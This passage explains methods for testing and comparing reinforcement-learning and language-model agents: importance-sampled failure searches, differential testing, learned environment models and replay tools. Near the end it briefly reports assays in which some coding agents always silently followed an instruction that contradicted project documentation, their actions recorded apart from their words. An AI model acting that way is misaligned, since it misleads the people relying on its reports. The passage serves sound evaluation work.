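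The predictions only need to rank the start positions correctly. Suppose an early version of the agent falls 10% of the time from an awkward posture and 0.1% of the time from an easy one, and the finished agent falls a thousand times less often from both. A predictor that learned only from the early version would overestimate both rates by a factor of a thousand, but the search would still pick the awkward posture.

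The method works only if the finished agent fails in roughly the same places as its earlier versions. Robot C, which can't detect forklifts, would have hit them throughout training, so those collisions would lead the search to the crossing. If another robot discovered a risky shortcut in the last hours of training, the method would have no earlier accidents there to learn from.

### Weighting the results

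A search that finds a fall in 33 episodes has not shown that the agent falls once in 33 episodes. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of start position $x$ in ordinary runs and $q(x)$ is its probability in the search. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary average, provided that every position that contributes to the ordinary average has a nonzero probability in the search.

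In the warehouse where one episode in 200 has a spill, the spill turns robot A's usual lead of 1 point into −299. Suppose a developer puts a spill in half of the test runs:

| Start | Share of ordinary runs | Share of test runs | Weight | Robot A's lead | Weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | 0.5% | 50% | 0.01 | −299 | −2.99 |
| No spill | 99.5% | 50% | 1.99 | 1 | 1.99 |

Without weights, robot A appears worse by an average of 149 points per episode. With them, the average is (−2.99 + 1.99) / 2 = −0.5, which is correct. The weighted results also vary much less than ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points instead of 21. The developer can therefore estimate the average with a standard error of 0.25 in about 100 episodes instead of about 7,200.

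The weights are accurate only if the figure of one in 200 is. If the true figure is one in 400, the weights become 0.005 and 1.995, and the same test runs favor robot A. The search proves that the two robots behave differently when there is a spill, but it doesn't show how often spills occur.

Uesato and colleagues also worked out the best way to distribute the test runs. Let $f(x)$ be the true probability of failure from position $x$. A failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so the average square of the weighted results is

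$$\sum_x q(x)\,w(x)^2 f(x) = \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}$$

The mean is the same for every valid $q$, so minimizing this sum minimizes the variance. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one position to another makes no difference, which means that $p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)^2$ must be the same for all of them. This gives

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

If two positions are equally common and one is 100 times as likely to end in failure, that one should get ten times as many runs. In practice, the program uses the predictor in place of $f$. It draws an ordinary start position and keeps that position with a probability equal to the square root of the prediction.

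A poor prediction doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make a small sample misleading. If the predictor rates a dangerous position as nearly safe, the search will rarely test it, and most estimates will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside the search and using the ordinary tests' result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

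They aimed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. For the humanoid, this took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 without it. For driving, it took 750 with the predictor and 11,000 without it. Even with the predictor, measuring how often the humanoid falls took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one fall.

They then used the method to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so a developer would have had to pick one of those blindly. The weighted search soon found start positions that made the weak versions fall, and the version it selected was more than three times as reliable as a blind pick. This is good evidence that a search can help people choose between agents, but the conditions suited it because all 50 versions came from the same training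 process and probably failed in similar ways. For two agents with different training histories, a developer could train a predictor for each and use the higher of the two failure probabilities at each start position.

### Looking for cases where one agent beats the other

A failure search would miss a robot that never crashes but wastes half its battery. Differential testing, a method from software engineering, runs two programs on the same input and looks for different results, so nobody has to define the correct result in advance. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, applied it to reinforcement learning with a tool called Delta. They had only one agent to test, so they trained a second to compete with it:

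1. An existing tool spends two hours trying to make the agent fail, and Delta records every run.
2. Delta trains a challenger from these records, without running the simulator again.
3. For another two hours, Delta starts both agents from the same positions and flags each one from which the challenger earns more reward.

Delta creates new start positions by making small random changes to earlier ones. How often it reuses a start position $\sigma$ depends on a score that He and colleagues call its energy:

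$$E(\sigma) = \alpha D(\sigma) + \beta\, e^{R_{\text{challenger}} - R_{\text{agent}}} + \lambda\,(1 - I(\sigma))$$

$D$ measures how unfamiliar the states along the agent's path are, $R$ is the total reward that the agent and the challenger each earn, and $I$ is the share of the regions on the agent's path that the challenger also visits. The search therefore favors positions that are new, that the challenger handles better, or that send the two along different paths. The reward term also steers the search away from positions that are hopeless for both.

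As printed, that term can far outweigh the other two. If the challenger leads by 100 points, the term is about $10^{43}$, and the search would return to that position almost every time. CartPole scores go up to 500 and Hopper scores exceed 3,000, so the rewards would need rescaling first.

He and colleagues tried three methods of training the challenger on five standard control tasks. The most productive one gave these averages over five runs:

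| Task | Agent's average reward | Challenger's average reward | Cases where the challenger won | Distinct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

To count distinct cases, they divided the possible start positions into a grid and counted the cells with at least one case. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, the search found about 64 cases per cell, which suggests that it kept finding similar cases.

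On average, Delta found 2,518 cases per task, 50.2% more than the methods He and colleagues compared it with. These counts are weak evidence of which agent is better, because Delta reports only the positions where the challenger wins, by however small an amount, and does not weight them by how common they are. Acrobot has by far the most cases, but the challenger's average there is slightly lower than the agent's, with the gap inside the margin of error. Someone comparing two existing agents could use the same search with the second agent in place of the challenger, but should record both agents' wins.

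He and colleagues also claim that if the challenger fails to beat the agent, the agent must be close to optimal. That doesn't follow, because the challenger learned from the agent's own runs and may have the same blind spots.

### Steering agents into a chosen situation

Delta changes only the start of a run, but many situations arise in the middle. To reach these, a program needs to know which actions lead there. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that learns a simplified model of the environment from recorded runs. The program groups similar states into clusters and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one cluster to another. It splits a cluster if its states have different futures. Then it calculates the actions most likely to reach the goal, tries them in the simulator, and uses the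 new runs to improve the model.

In a moon-landing task, a policy calculated from the model performed at least as well as trained neural networks, so the model was accurate enough for planning. The same calculation can produce a policy for reaching any cluster in the model. To compare two robots at the crossing, a program could steer the simulation there as a forklift approaches, save that state, and run each robot from it. Robot C hits the forklift half the time and robot A never does, so ten runs of each would almost certainly reveal the difference, no matter how rarely forklifts cross the robots' path in ordinary deliveries.

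*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), a conference version of the work, uses the models to spread tests across the environment in this way and reports significant differences in how often two agents failed. Muškardin's *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024) describes these tests for agents trained with two common algorithms, PPO and DQN, on CartPole and the moon-landing task.

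The model has to be built from recorded runs, and it will be least reliable in states that few of them reached. The program also collects its extra runs with policies meant to succeed, so the model should improve most along successful routes. The search could therefore miss a divergence far from those routes.

Steering can also produce states that would never arise in use. Neither agent chooses the actions that steer a lander to a given state, so those actions might tip it to an angle that both agents always avoid. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts several agents that play Super Mario Bros. into dangerous situations and tests whether they survive. An agent that keeps well away from pits might do badly when placed at the edge of one and still be the safest player in ordinary play.

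Importance sampling gives zero weight to a state that never occurs, since $p(x) = 0$, whatever the agents do there. But the developer knows $p$ only for the simulator. A moved coin in CoinRun would also have had zero weight during training, and Uesato and colleagues' search would never have tried one because it draws only ordinary start positions. Someone who knows where the agent will be used has to judge whether each state the search finds could occur there.

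### Comparing versions of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides which software tools to use, for example to look up an order and issue a refund. Developers often change the model, its instructions or the surrounding code, and want to know what else changed. Exact comparison works for actions in a game but not for text, because it would count "Your refund is on its way" and "We've sent your refund" as a disagreement. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) therefore recommends comparing meanings, for instance by having another language model score the answers, but warns that the scorer may be biased or inconsistent.

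An alternative is to ignore the wording and compare what the agents do. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests that check the record of a run for the right action, such as searching for events in a city, whatever language the user writes in. *AgentAssay* (2026) reduces each run to 14 numbers that reflect features such as the pattern of tool use. It compares two versions with Hotelling's $T^2$ test, which extends the t-test to several measurements at once. Such a summary could easily miss a refund sent to the wrong customer, because the pattern of tool use would be the same.

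It is also hard to return to the moment where two versions diverge. Nobody can take back an email to a customer to see what the other version would have done. According to *Chronicle* (2026), even rerunning the same agent rarely reproduces a failure. A language model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The data that the tools read may have changed, and retries can alter how many times a step runs.

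*Chronicle* proposes recording a failed run and replaying most of it. Suppose an agent refunded the same order twice because its code never checked for an earlier refund. The developer adds a check, then runs only the refund step with the new code and takes everything else from the record, including the language model's responses. The old code would fail this test by issuing the second refund again, while the new code should block it.

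The benchmark in *Chronicle* consists of six recorded failures. Replaying the full record reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling a language model. The tests that ran new code for selected steps flagged all six failures when the fix was missing, and accepted both the fixed versions and harmless edits. They also caught deliberately broken fixes that a test using only recorded results could not catch, presumably because such a test never runs the changed code.

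These results are encouraging, but they cover only six failures. Even if those were a random sample of real incidents, the 95% upper limit on the share that the tests would miss would be about 39%. The method also suits code changes better than model changes. If an update replaces the language model, the recorded responses come from the old model, so the developer has to call the new one and compare many runs.

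*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A third model describes how each pair of responses differs, and a program groups similar descriptions and summarizes each group as a statement that one model does something more often than the other. With so many responses, some of these statements will describe coincidences.

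*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) limits such false alarms by testing each statement on prompts that played no part in suggesting it. If the program proposed 100 differences and none were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would still pass about five. The method therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

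$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The procedure accepts the $k$ statements with the smallest p-values. With 100 statements, a statement that is the only one to pass must have a p-value of at most 0.0005. If the tests are independent, the procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted statements to 5% or less. It doesn't measure whether a difference matters, so a slight change in politeness could pass as easily as a habit of inventing facts.

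A sample of ordinary prompts, like a sample of ordinary episodes, will usually miss a rare difference. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) instead gives many models the same situations, each written to force a choice. In one, a coding agent receives an instruction that contradicts its project's documentation, and the test environment records what the agent does separately from what it says. Some agents never silently followed the instruction, while others always did.

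The same model could also behave differently when Parikh ran it inside different software, so comparing two models on their own is not enough to choose between two agents built on them. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) recommends changing one part at a time, such as keeping the model fixed to study the software around it, and also testing the complete combinations that people will use.
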